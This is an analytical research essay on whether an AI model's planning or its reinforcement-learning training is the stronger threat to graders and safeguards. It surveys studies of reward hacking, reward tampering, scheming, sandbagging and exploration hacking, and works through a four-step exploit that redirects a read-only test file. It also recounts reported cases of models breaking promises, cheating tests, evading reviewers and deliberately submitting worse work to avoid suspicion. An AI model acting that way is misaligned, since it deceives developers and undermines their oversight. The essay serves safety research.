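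In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models' reasoning about tests and oversight, which they call metagaming. OpenAI reports that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a safety test. Training can therefore make reasoning about a grader at run time more common.

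Outside such tests, agents have also looked for information about how they are scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them.

### Habit or pretraining text

Pretraining text explains some of these exploits much better than others. People have written a great deal about using a chess engine to cheat, and looking for an answer file is not a new idea. But Roth and colleagues added the Wordle bug themselves, so the model that explained how to use it had probably never read about it. The model had general knowledge about code from text, but it still had to work out what a one-letter guess would do. Since all language models get much of their world model from text, the useful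 question is whether the text described the exploit itself or only facts from which the model could derive it.

Planting an arbitrary answer helps only a little. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, a model has to count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, but the checker rejects the true count and accepts only a planted eight-digit number. No model could remember that number from pretraining, but it could have read that image files contain hidden data and that answers sometimes turn up in logs, which is enough to find the number.

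Earlier training is harder to rule out. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, a gap that pretraining alone cannot explain. Reinforcement learning might have taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, or it might have made R1-Zero better at planning towards any result that a script can check. The comparison therefore does not show whether R1-Zero's exploits came from habit or planning.

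AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that the details of training had a large effect. Roth and colleagues' results across 21 games also suggest that training matters, because models differed sharply in which exploits they used. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but used bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of runs and opened answer files in only 10%. A system that picked whatever it predicted would win should use exploits more evenly, unless it failed to find some of them. The differences may exist because developers had trained some models not to open answer files but not to avoid unfamiliar bugs. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bug use may have been accidental.

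Either planning or a learned habit could explain why models cheat more on harder games. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues showed that policy gradients can reinforce exploits strongly on hard problems and barely on easy ones. A model could therefore learn a habit of cheating when a problem looks hard, and behave much like a planner that compares its options.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

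The example of editing test files suggested that habit and prediction lead to different behaviour when the facts change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to run right, which looks the same as seeking the coin until somebody moves it. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* similarly distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from flexible pursuit of reward. It argues that many current problems look like reflexes, because they persist even when the context contains evidence that should remove the reason for them.

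The Wordle bug would be a good basis for such a test. In half the games, the code would fill in a short guess with letters from the secret word, and in the other half with blanks. The model could read the code in both. A model with a habit of making short guesses would make them equally often in both halves, while a planner would make them only where they reveal letters. A model might also have a trained habit of reading code to look for bugs. That habit would explain why it read the code, but to make short guesses only where they reveal letters, it would still have to plan by predicting what each guess would do.

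*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment that gave a model a hint it could exploit against the user's instructions and varied the stated chance of an audit. The model responded somewhat to that chance but was still willing to exploit the hint when it was almost certain to be caught. When told that a human would review any violation, it often reasoned that the threat was a bluff. A model acting purely from habit should not respond to the audit rate, and a planner that believed the prompt and wanted to avoid being caught should have stopped. The result could come from a mixture of habit and planning, or from a planner that did not believe what it was told. Højmark and colleagues instil contrasting beliefs in models before comparing their behaviour, so that the test does not depend on a model trusting its prompt.

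Knowing a model's training data would help test the other explanation. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of exploits that emerge in training, used models from late 2024 because later ones had usually had reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A run-time experiment could use the same models for the same reason. A model whose whole pretraining text is public would be better still, because researchers could search the text for descriptions of the exploit. But such a model might be too weak to plan well, in which case its failure to find the exploit would be little evidence about stronger models.

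The remaining safeguard is to record the model's prediction before its first attempt, so that nobody mistakes an explanation made up afterwards for foresight. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the reasoning of 72% of exploit episodes, but AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write, rarely produced any reasoning for that step. Missing reasoning could mean that the model acted from habit, or that it planned without writing the plan down. Requiring a written prediction would avoid this gap but might itself prompt the model to plan. Researchers could check by running the same games without the request and comparing how often the model makes the revealing guess.

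## Whether an agent that foresees an exploit takes it

A planner can find an exploit and still not use it. The coding model from earlier hard-coded outputs if it scored plans by expected reward, but with the same predictions it kept debugging if it scored them by the chance of a working program.

A gradient update has no step for rejecting an exploit, so it raises the probability of a program that hard-codes the answers just as it would for an honest program with the same reward. But training can reinforce only the programs that the model writes, so if a model foresees an exploit during training and declines to use it, the exploit isn't reinforced. How often models decline depends on what reinforcement learning teaches them to aim for, which researchers dispute.

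### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common expectation that a capable system trained on reward would end up pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot tidies, its network works out where the rubbish is and how to grab it, and the reward strengthens those habits. The update doesn't require the network to represent the button, because the reward in the policy gradient is only a number that scales the update. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but withdrew this in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The revised claim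 is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Turner's next premise is that real agents do not try every action. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward. One is value iteration, which keeps an estimate V of the value of every state s and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

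Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Turner imagines a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If γ is 0.9 and a state worth 1,000 lies ten moves away, ten rounds of updates give the starting state a value of about 349. Staying put for a reward of 1 per move is worth only 10, so the agent heads for the drug. But value iteration considers every action in every state, whereas a real agent learns from what it does. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

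The last premise is that once the robot understands the button, it can predict that pressing it would bring a reward, which would make it press more and tidy less. Suppose it would otherwise clear 10 pieces of rubbish a day for 100 days, but would lose interest in tidying within five days of one press. By its present goal, pressing is worth at most 50 pieces and declining is worth 1,000, so it declines. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading (directly stimulating their own reward system) for the same reason, just as someone who cares about dogs does not want to stop caring about them.

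Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. If the robot pressed the button by chance before it could foresee the effect, training would make it press again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it does. Turner also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

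### Today's reward function and tomorrow's

Whether a planner would tamper with its own reward has a formal answer if we know how it scores its predictions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can change the program that computes their reward. Write S_t for the state at time t and Θ_t for the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

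$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

and so gains from any change to the settings that raises later rewards. Another design scores every simulated future with the settings in force now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

This agent gains nothing directly from a more generous reward function in the future.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent can push two rocks and a diamond into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Visiting a user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the settings.

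| How the agent plans | What it does | Final reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay, then collects all three | 3 |
| Uses today's settings, and expects its later actions to follow later settings | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks | 2 |
| Uses today's settings, and ignores how later settings will affect its later actions | Lets the user correct it, and collects the diamond | 1 |

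The agent in the middle row reasons as Turner's robot does. It foresees that changing its reward would change its behaviour, so it avoids the change. But its goal was wrong, so it avoids the designers' corrections as well as tampering. These results also rest on assumptions, such as that others cannot see the reward function. If they could, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

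A language model learns how to choose between predicted outcomes during training, and nobody programs it with either formula. The argument over Turner's essay is largely about which way of choosing it learns.

### Christiano, Cannell and Byrnes

In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a policy that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the first policy. Turner's agent can learn to care about the task instead only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if reward and task completion differ only when the agent seizes control of its reward, the agent could learn to care about the task and never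 encounter the difference. But when people rate a model's answers, he argued, the model can almost always score slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most.

How much a slight advantage matters depends on how often the model already reasons this way. For a rough calculation, we can treat the two ways of deciding as two actions in the softmax policy from earlier, with a step size of 1. If aiming at the rating earns 0.83 on average and aiming at the task earns 0.80, a policy that starts out aiming at the rating 1% of the time takes about 1,800 steps to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 167,000. Christiano's argument gives the direction of the pressure, but a run may end long before the pressure has much effect.

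Turner thinks selecting for something does not generally produce agents that pursue it. For example, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans mostly pursue other things. Christiano replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Turner also points out that people usually don't pursue reward itself. Christiano considered this weak evidence because human brains do much more than search for behaviour with a high reward.

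Turner and Jacob Cannell discussed an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for every raspberry and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. Turner thought it might avoid the blueberry, because the reward would train it to seek blueberries. Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it must also be able to predict the reward, so it would go for the blueberry unless something else stopped it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model, would go for it.

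He is probably right about EfficientZero, because its planner scores moves by learned predictions of reward. But an agent can predict a reward without choosing by it. A person can expect a drug to be intensely pleasant and refuse it, and a planner that scored futures by the number of raspberries would likewise turn down a high predicted reward if it led to fewer raspberries. Turner replied that people recognised vices as habits that feed on themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward system, but he was unsure how strong an agent's foresight would have to be to have this effect.

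Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, preferred a weaker claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent that explored perfectly would try dropping an anvil on its own head, so designers would presumably let it choose what to explore. After its first few rewards, it might come to want task completion, or reward, or both. If it mainly wanted task completion and understood its situation, it could choose to avoid cases where reward and task completion differ, as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs. Leaving those cases unexplored would keep its goals stable. Byrnes worried that agents might lock in their goals before the programmers had got them right, and he did not offer this as a safety measure.

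A model can influence its training in this way. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to avoid certain rewarded behaviour, and some of the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring it out.

Byrnes's mechanism works best when the dangerous cases are rare and easy to recognise. A person can avoid cocaine, but could not avoid an addictive drug that was in every meal. If the rater's preferences differ slightly from the real task almost everywhere, as Finnveden suggests, an agent can't escape the pressure to exploit those differences by choosing where to explore.

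### Learning inside the network

Turner's restriction to model-free methods doesn't exclude networks that themselves learn from reward or plan for it, because a model-free method can train such a network. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds occasionally swap. A network with no memory learns to pull the better lever, and keeps pulling the same lever after a swap if training has stopped. A network that receives its past pulls and rewards as input can learn, from the same policy gradient, the more general policy of switching levers after enough failures.

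If a swap has a 1% chance of having happened before the latest pulls, the odds of a swap after n failures in a row are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^n$$

The chance of a swap is then 39% after three failures and 72% after four, so the best policy is to switch after the fourth. The network's parameters do not change while it does this. The network behaves as though it had a model of the levers, although the outer training method that produced it contains none.

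Language models can adapt in this way too. GPT-4o mini never edited its checklist in 10,000 fresh attempts, but sometimes did so after seeing its low reward and reflecting on it. Adapting like this does not make an agent a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since that requires choosing reward over the task, and in the lever game the two are the same. But it does mean that we can't tell what a trained network aims at from the name of its training algorithm.

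### Motives that earn the same reward

Motives that lead to the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, so reward can't be used to distinguish them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a learned reward model. A model that wants reward for its own sake would do well. So would a schemer, which wants something after deployment, such as long-term power, and scores well so that developers will deploy it. A model with several narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and getting a high score from the reward model when there is one, would also do well.

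A model motivated only to do what its developers intended will usually score slightly lower, because training sometimes rewards something else. This is close to Christiano's argument, but Mallen and Shlegeris also give reasons why training may not produce the best-scoring motive. Many current models probably finish training without learning some exploits that would have been reinforced, because they never tried them. A patchwork of habits may also be quicker to run than general reasoning about reward. But the patchwork does worse on unfamiliar tasks, where the model can predict what would score well but has no habit to apply, so a wide variety of training tasks should favour more general motives. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, the patchwork may be enough.

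Developers sometimes credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, to see whether it accepts. A model that wants reward should accept. A schemer may refuse to avoid being found out, and a model with the intended motives would refuse because the action is harmful. Developers therefore learn much more about a model's motives when it accepts than when it refuses.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

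Experiments can separate some of these motives by changing what a model believes earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, mentioned in the previous section. Two copies of a model are fine-tuned on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. None of the documents show a model acting on the preferences.

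They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% break the promise | 24% break the promise |
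| Late in training | 87% break the promise | 9% break the promise |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version also responded much more strongly in a second test, which tempted it to falsify regulatory reports.

To check that this was not specific to honesty, Højmark and colleagues tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Let p be the rate at which a model uses a style after training on documents in which the grader prefers that style and another party prefers the opposite. Let q be the rate when the documents swap the two preferences. Their measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

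$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less, so the rise was not simply due to later versions absorbing documents better.

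These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's choices depend increasingly on what the grader rewards, as Christiano expected. They fit less well with Turner's expectation that reward would be only a secondary motive, at least for models without safety training on tasks like these. But they come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to gain something else.

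Learning an exploit can strengthen the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to cheat by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals, using documents that never mentioned the exploits. On short Python tasks where the grader and another party preferred different ways of building a list, the average shift towards the grader's choice was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat.

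In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), language models in four games with different built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that rewarding a model for exploits in the kind of reinforcement learning used for production models can make it misaligned in unrelated situations. Changing the training instructions to permit the exploit is a partial remedy, because the model then doesn't learn to get its reward by disobeying.

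### Declining an exploit during training and afterwards

Foresight protects a model throughout training only if it works almost every time. If all 786,000 programs in the run by Li and colleagues had offered the same exploit, and the model had declined it 99.9% of the time, it would still have used the exploit about 786 times. That is within the range at which exploit use rose rapidly in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but occasional lapses may be enough for training to gradually remove the model's reluctance.

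Turner's robot avoids the button because the reward would change its goals, a reason that also applies mainly during training. After training, the parameters stay fixed, so taking the same exploit doesn't change the model unless developers later train on the record. A model whose only aim was to preserve its goals would then have no reason to refuse, but one that aimed to write working code would still refuse to hard-code the answers, because it could predict that the program would fail on other inputs.

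Protection against exploits therefore comes from the model's goals, and foresight makes the model better at pursuing them. A model that aims to help the user can use foresight to avoid an exploit it has never tried, while one that aims to satisfy the grader can use it to find exploits that no training run sampled. Foresight can also help a model hide its exploits. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

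## Whether planning is the stronger source of pressure on safeguards

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from using an exploit, such as a read-only test file, a program that monitors the model's commands, or a reluctance that the model learned in training. The argument that planning threatens safeguards more than training does has four premises:

1. Training reinforces only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, or that it can reach through small improvements.
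2. A planner can evaluate actions that nobody has tried.
3. Some exploits that matter take several unusual steps, so training never comes across them, but a planner could work them out.
4. A planner that finds such an exploit may use it.

If all four are true, a safeguard that held throughout training can fail once the trained model plans.

### Who makes the argument

Part of the argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article about banning bad behaviour case by case. When designers penalise a high-scoring option they did not want, the best remaining option is often very similar and falls just outside the ban. If they forbid a system that maximises human happiness from giving people heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick with much the same effect. This happens when a system searches for ways to score well in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring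 options. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to avoid the problem, because if a program may not play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none is a near-copy of it.

Other kinds of search can also get round bans in this way. When Lyu and colleagues banned the exploit their policy favoured, another took its place. In one of these runs, they expected the replacement to be a fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so training favoured it only slightly. A false claim of authority, which had lower exposure, took over instead. All the candidates in these runs were patterns the policy already produced, but a planner can replace a banned exploit with one it has never tried.

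Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, thinks the danger comes from the strength of the search, whatever kind of system does it. The essay *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness* applies this idea both to an AI that acts on its own plans and to one that only writes down plans that would work. In both cases, someone has to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the disastrous ones. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has questioned how broadly this applies, because a system trained to do science might become very good at it while remaining bad at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky compares this to training a system to drive only red cars, which would almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too.

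Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* applies the argument to safeguards inside the model. Soares imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has learned in training to cut off any thought that resembles deceiving its operators. It notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the AI cannot think about avoiding review. Instead, it translates the situation into an abstract network and searches for the best route, a general technique that has worked on other problems. The search suggests sending a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. This evades the reviewers without triggering the learned block, because the AI never had to recognise deception in a network diagram during training.

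Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, but uses it to show that training can reward each technique separately, on harmless problems, without the harmful combination ever coming up. Training the AI not to look at problems from new angles would prevent this, but it would also cripple the AI. Soares sees two other solutions. Developers could ensure that deceiving the operators really would not help the AI, or they could understand its thinking well enough to know that it will never combine its techniques in this way.

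In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether the schemer from the last section could pass tests meant to reveal its motives. It would do so because it reasons that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own training. But Carlsmith also questioned whether gradient descent could turn an honest model into a schemer through small changes that each improve the reward, and noted that scheming takes extra reasoning, which reduces the model's performance somewhat.

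To estimate roughly how much computation scheming uses, Carlsmith imagined a model that can do up to 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, the schemer loses 0.1% of its available steps. But because a schemer could have any of a wide range of goals, its goal can be simpler, which might save a millionth of the model's parameters. Carlsmith guessed that the lost computation outweighs the saved parameters, so training would push slightly against schemers, though the effect might be too small to matter.

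### A four-step exploit

Suppose the coding model's test file is now read-only, and so is a settings file that records where the script should look for the tests. To cheat, the model has to do four things in order:

1. Copy the test file and change the expected answers in the copy.
2. Make the settings file writable.
3. Edit the settings file so that the script uses the altered copy.
4. Delete the saved result of the last run, so that the script runs again.

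The policy earns no reward until it completes all four steps. If it takes each step with probability 0.01, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. At 256 samples per training step, the sequence would appear about once every 390,000 training steps on average. The run of 786,000 programs described earlier would have had less than a 1% chance of containing it.

Partial rewards would change this. If the first step earned a reward by itself, it would appear about 2.6 times per training step. On the timing curve fitted by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit sampled that often takes off after about 110 training steps. Once the first step was common, the model would sample the second just as often, and so on, so learning all four might take about 430 training steps. This estimate is rough because the curve comes from a different task and assumes the exploit earns clearly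 more than the model's other answers.

A planner doesn't need partial rewards if it works backwards from the goal. Suppose it considers 100 possible actions at each of four stages. It first checks which action would make the script run again and report success, and finds that deleting the saved result would, if the script is reading altered tests. It then checks which action would make the script read altered tests, and so on back to the beginning. This takes 400 checks, whereas working forwards could mean trying 100 million sequences of four actions. If two actions looked promising at each stage and the planner had to follow up both, it would still need only 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 checks.

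The planner's predictions may be wrong. If each chosen step has a 90% chance of working as predicted, a four-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, and a 20-step plan succeeds only 12% of the time. A planner choosing among 100 actions also tends to pick ones that its world model overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse, which makes 90% harder to achieve. The planner can improve its chances by checking each result before continuing, for example by reading the settings file after editing it.

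Planning can also supply training with examples. If the model tries the four-step plan in 5% of its attempts during training, a batch of 256 contains about 13 tries and 8 successes. By the same curve, the exploit would take off within about 30 steps. If the model tried the plan only once in a thousand attempts, takeoff would come after about 1,800 steps, still long before the exploit was likely to appear once by chance. Training would make the plan more common only if its 66% success rate were higher than that of the model's other attempts, so the plan would become rarer if honest work succeeded 80% of the time.

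Once the exploit has become common, the model may no longer need to plan it. Training could turn the sequence of actions into a habit, or it could strengthen the more general practice of looking for a way to change the script, which would carry over to other folders.

### Four groups of exploits

Exploits therefore differ in whether repeated trial can find them and in whether a planner can work them out.

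| | A planner can work it out | A planner cannot work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trial finds it | Changing the answers in an unprotected test file | Submitting a lone "{" to a judge that happens to accept it |
| Repeated trial does not find it | The four-step change to the settings | Entering a random eight-digit code that skips the tests and is stored nowhere the model can read |

The eight-digit code has the same one-in-100-million chance as the four-step exploit, but the model has no information it could use to work out the code. Nothing in the judge's instructions suggests that the lone "{" would work, but a policy that occasionally produces it will be rewarded.

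Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of the BrowseComp answers is probably the closest recorded case to the four-step exploit, since no single step gave the model the answer. It's hard to imagine a policy doing this by chance, although earlier training may well have taught the model to look for leaked answers.

Exploits can move between groups. Once researchers publish that a judge accepts "{", a planner that has read about it can use it too. If a designer adds partial credit to help a struggling model learn, trial and error may become able to find the four-step exploit. A planner that can run experiments, for example in a copy of the folder, can also find exploits it could not predict. By contrast, closing off the settings file would make the four-step exploit useless to everybody.

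### Whether training adapts to a safeguard

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the common comparison between AI alignment and computer security. Pope points out that a security defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope argues that a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time is much closer to a full solution, because gradient descent does not change its own tendencies to defeat the method. Pope also compares a trained predictor to water, which settles wherever its gravitational energy is lowest but doesn't dig out lakebeds to sink further.

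The comparison to water suits gradient descent well because both move downhill from wherever they are. A planner trying to lower the water would consider digging.

For graders, whether Pope is right depends on which exploits the safeguard misses. Suppose a filter catches 99% of all exploit attempts at random. An exploit with an exposure of 2 then has an exposure of 0.02, and its predicted takeoff on the timing curve moves from about step 140 to about step 16,000. If the filter instead always catches some exploits and always misses others, training shifts to the ones it misses. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit, this shift took only 10 or 20 extra steps. So training does adapt to a fixed safeguard, as long as the policy already samples something that gets through. A planner that knew what the filter missed would use only those exploits, even if it had never tried them before,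 so the 99% catch rate would not apply to it.

Pope accepts that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. The dispute is about whether ordinary training would produce one. In a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope and Nora Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely", because training could put the circuitry behind the plot to better use. This is a stronger version of Carlsmith's point about the resources that extra reasoning uses. The argument works best against a plot that the model maintains constantly and that needs its own circuitry. The four-step exploit needs only a general understanding of files and scripts, which the model also uses for honest work, so gradient descent has little to remove.

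*Some quick thoughts* replies that developers would still need to specify a goal that is safe to optimise very hard, and then ensure that the AI pursued it rather than something that merely correlated with it in training. Steve Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, mostly disagrees for other reasons. Even if controlling AI were technically easy, Byrnes would still be pessimistic because of competition between developers and the difficulty of coordinating.

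In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not supply the evidence its title calls for. That is a fair criticism of Soares's laboratory story, which was never meant as evidence, but experiments can test the narrower argument about exploits. If researchers sampled a policy very heavily, listed every exploit it produced, and then found that asking the same model to look for exploits never added any to the list, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The model that worked out what a one-letter guess would reveal in Wordle is some evidence for it, but that is a single case.

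### Millions of attempts against one

Training can try the same thing millions of times, and the computer resets the folder after each failure. A planner acting in the real world may get one attempt, and a 66% chance of success is poor if failure means people discover the attempt and shut the system down. Training has a large advantage with exploits that rarely work. If a tampered test gets past a faulty monitor once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that tampers 1% of the time would succeed about eight times in 786,000 programs, while a planner with one attempt would almost certainly fail.

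But the contrast depends on how developers deploy the model. If a million people each use the same model on a different folder, and it tries an exploit in one folder in a thousand, it makes a thousand attempts. Most failed attempts would have little consequence for the model unless somebody collected them and noticed the pattern. The objection is much stronger for a plan that must succeed the first time, such as a plan to escape the developer's control.

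Training also puts much more pressure than planning on whatever it does reach. Carlsmith imagines that for every goal that would not lead to scheming, there are 2¹⁰⁰ that would. Even then, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals would be enough to overcome those odds. Planning leaves the parameters unchanged, so a model that finds an exploit in one conversation is no more likely to find it in the next, unless it keeps notes or its developers train it on the transcript.

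The first premise also needs qualifying, because training can make a behaviour more likely even if the model has never produced it. For example, a tiny language model learned to switch tools under a rule where it had never tried switching. A similar gradual process might eventually lead to the four-step exploit, though nobody has shown this happening over a long chain of unrewarded steps.

### Where the planner's knowledge comes from

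A planner's knowledge comes from training. A language model has learned that scripts read settings files because gradient descent trained it to predict text about them, so one could say that gradient descent indirectly found the four-step exploit.

I think this is true but changes little about safeguards. With 100 familiar actions, there are 100 million sequences of four, and training could teach the model all about each action while sampling almost none of the sequences. A record of safe behaviour in training covers only the sequences the model tried, but the model can use its knowledge of the actions to evaluate the rest.

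The objection does suggest a remedy, leaving some knowledge out. A model that has never read how its grader works must find out or guess. But most of the knowledge behind the four-step exploit is general, and a coding model that didn't understand file permissions or settings files would be a bad coding model. Soares describes the same difficulty with problem-solving techniques.

### What the planner does not know about the safeguard

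The planner's world model may be wrong about the safeguard that matters, and developers can make this more likely by keeping the safeguard secret. If the planner is 90% sure of each step in a four-step plan, the plan has a 66% chance of success. If it is only 50% sure of the fourth step, because it doesn't know whether a monitor is watching the settings file, that chance drops to 36%.

How much this deters the planner depends on what failure costs it. Suppose it scores plans by reward, with 1 for passing the tests and an average of 0.2 for honest work, and loses an amount c if it gets caught. With the better odds, cheating is worthwhile as long as

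$$0.66 - 0.34\,c > 0.2$$

which holds until c is about 1.3. With the worse odds, the limit falls to about 0.26, so a much smaller penalty is enough. The planner also has to believe in the penalty, unlike the model described earlier that often dismissed a near-certain audit as a bluff.

Secrecy does not stop repeated trial, because a policy gradient needs only the grader's score. Adding steps, by contrast, makes an exploit far rarer in sampling but requires only another hundred or so checks from a planner. A designer who has protected a grader against one kind of search therefore cannot assume that it is protected against the other.

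### Whether the planner uses what it finds

Whether a planner takes an exploit depends on its goals, and researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches models to want reward. Pope argues that a model's values don't have to withstand every possible attack. People can be tortured into acting against their morals, but they try to avoid torture. An AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to keep its values could similarly avoid the situations that would break them. Better planning in such a model would strengthen the safeguards, since the model could spot the flaw in the settings file and report it.

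In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith suggests that an AI with strange motives might be reliable enough, since image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make and are still reliable enough for practical use. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still seems extremely dangerous to Carlsmith to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to gain power.

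I find the argument convincing for safeguards that an exploit can defeat only through several steps that earn no reward individually. Against these, a capable planner is clearly the greater threat. Training is the greater threat where a grader has odd flaws that nobody would predict, and the two are worse together than either alone, since training can reinforce whatever planning discovers. How much planning matters overall depends on the number of important exploits that take several steps, which no one has counted.

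### Testing for both

Auditing exposure before training covers the exploits that repeated trial would find, and it takes fairly little compute. Lyu and colleagues used about 12 GPU-hours for their audits, compared with about 175 for the main training runs. They used 4,000 samples to estimate how often a policy produced each pattern. In their core runs, no exploit took off with an exposure below 1.92, and this threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with new judges.

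An audit needs more samples when the run is longer. With 256 samples per step, a pattern that the judge always accepts has an exposure of 1.92 if its propensity is 0.75%, and an audit of 4,000 samples would contain about 30 examples of it. The runs studied lasted 300 steps. If the timing curve still held for a run of 10,000 steps, an exploit with a propensity of about 0.012% could take off before the end. An audit of 4,000 samples would miss it about 61% of the time, and the audit would need about 25,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

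An audit also covers only the starting policy and the patterns somebody thought to list. It leaves out the training settings, which Deng and colleagues found to matter too. A model may learn to plan better during the run, and its propensity for the four-step exploit could rise from one in 100 million at the start to 5% halfway through, so it would be worth repeating the audit on saved versions of the model.

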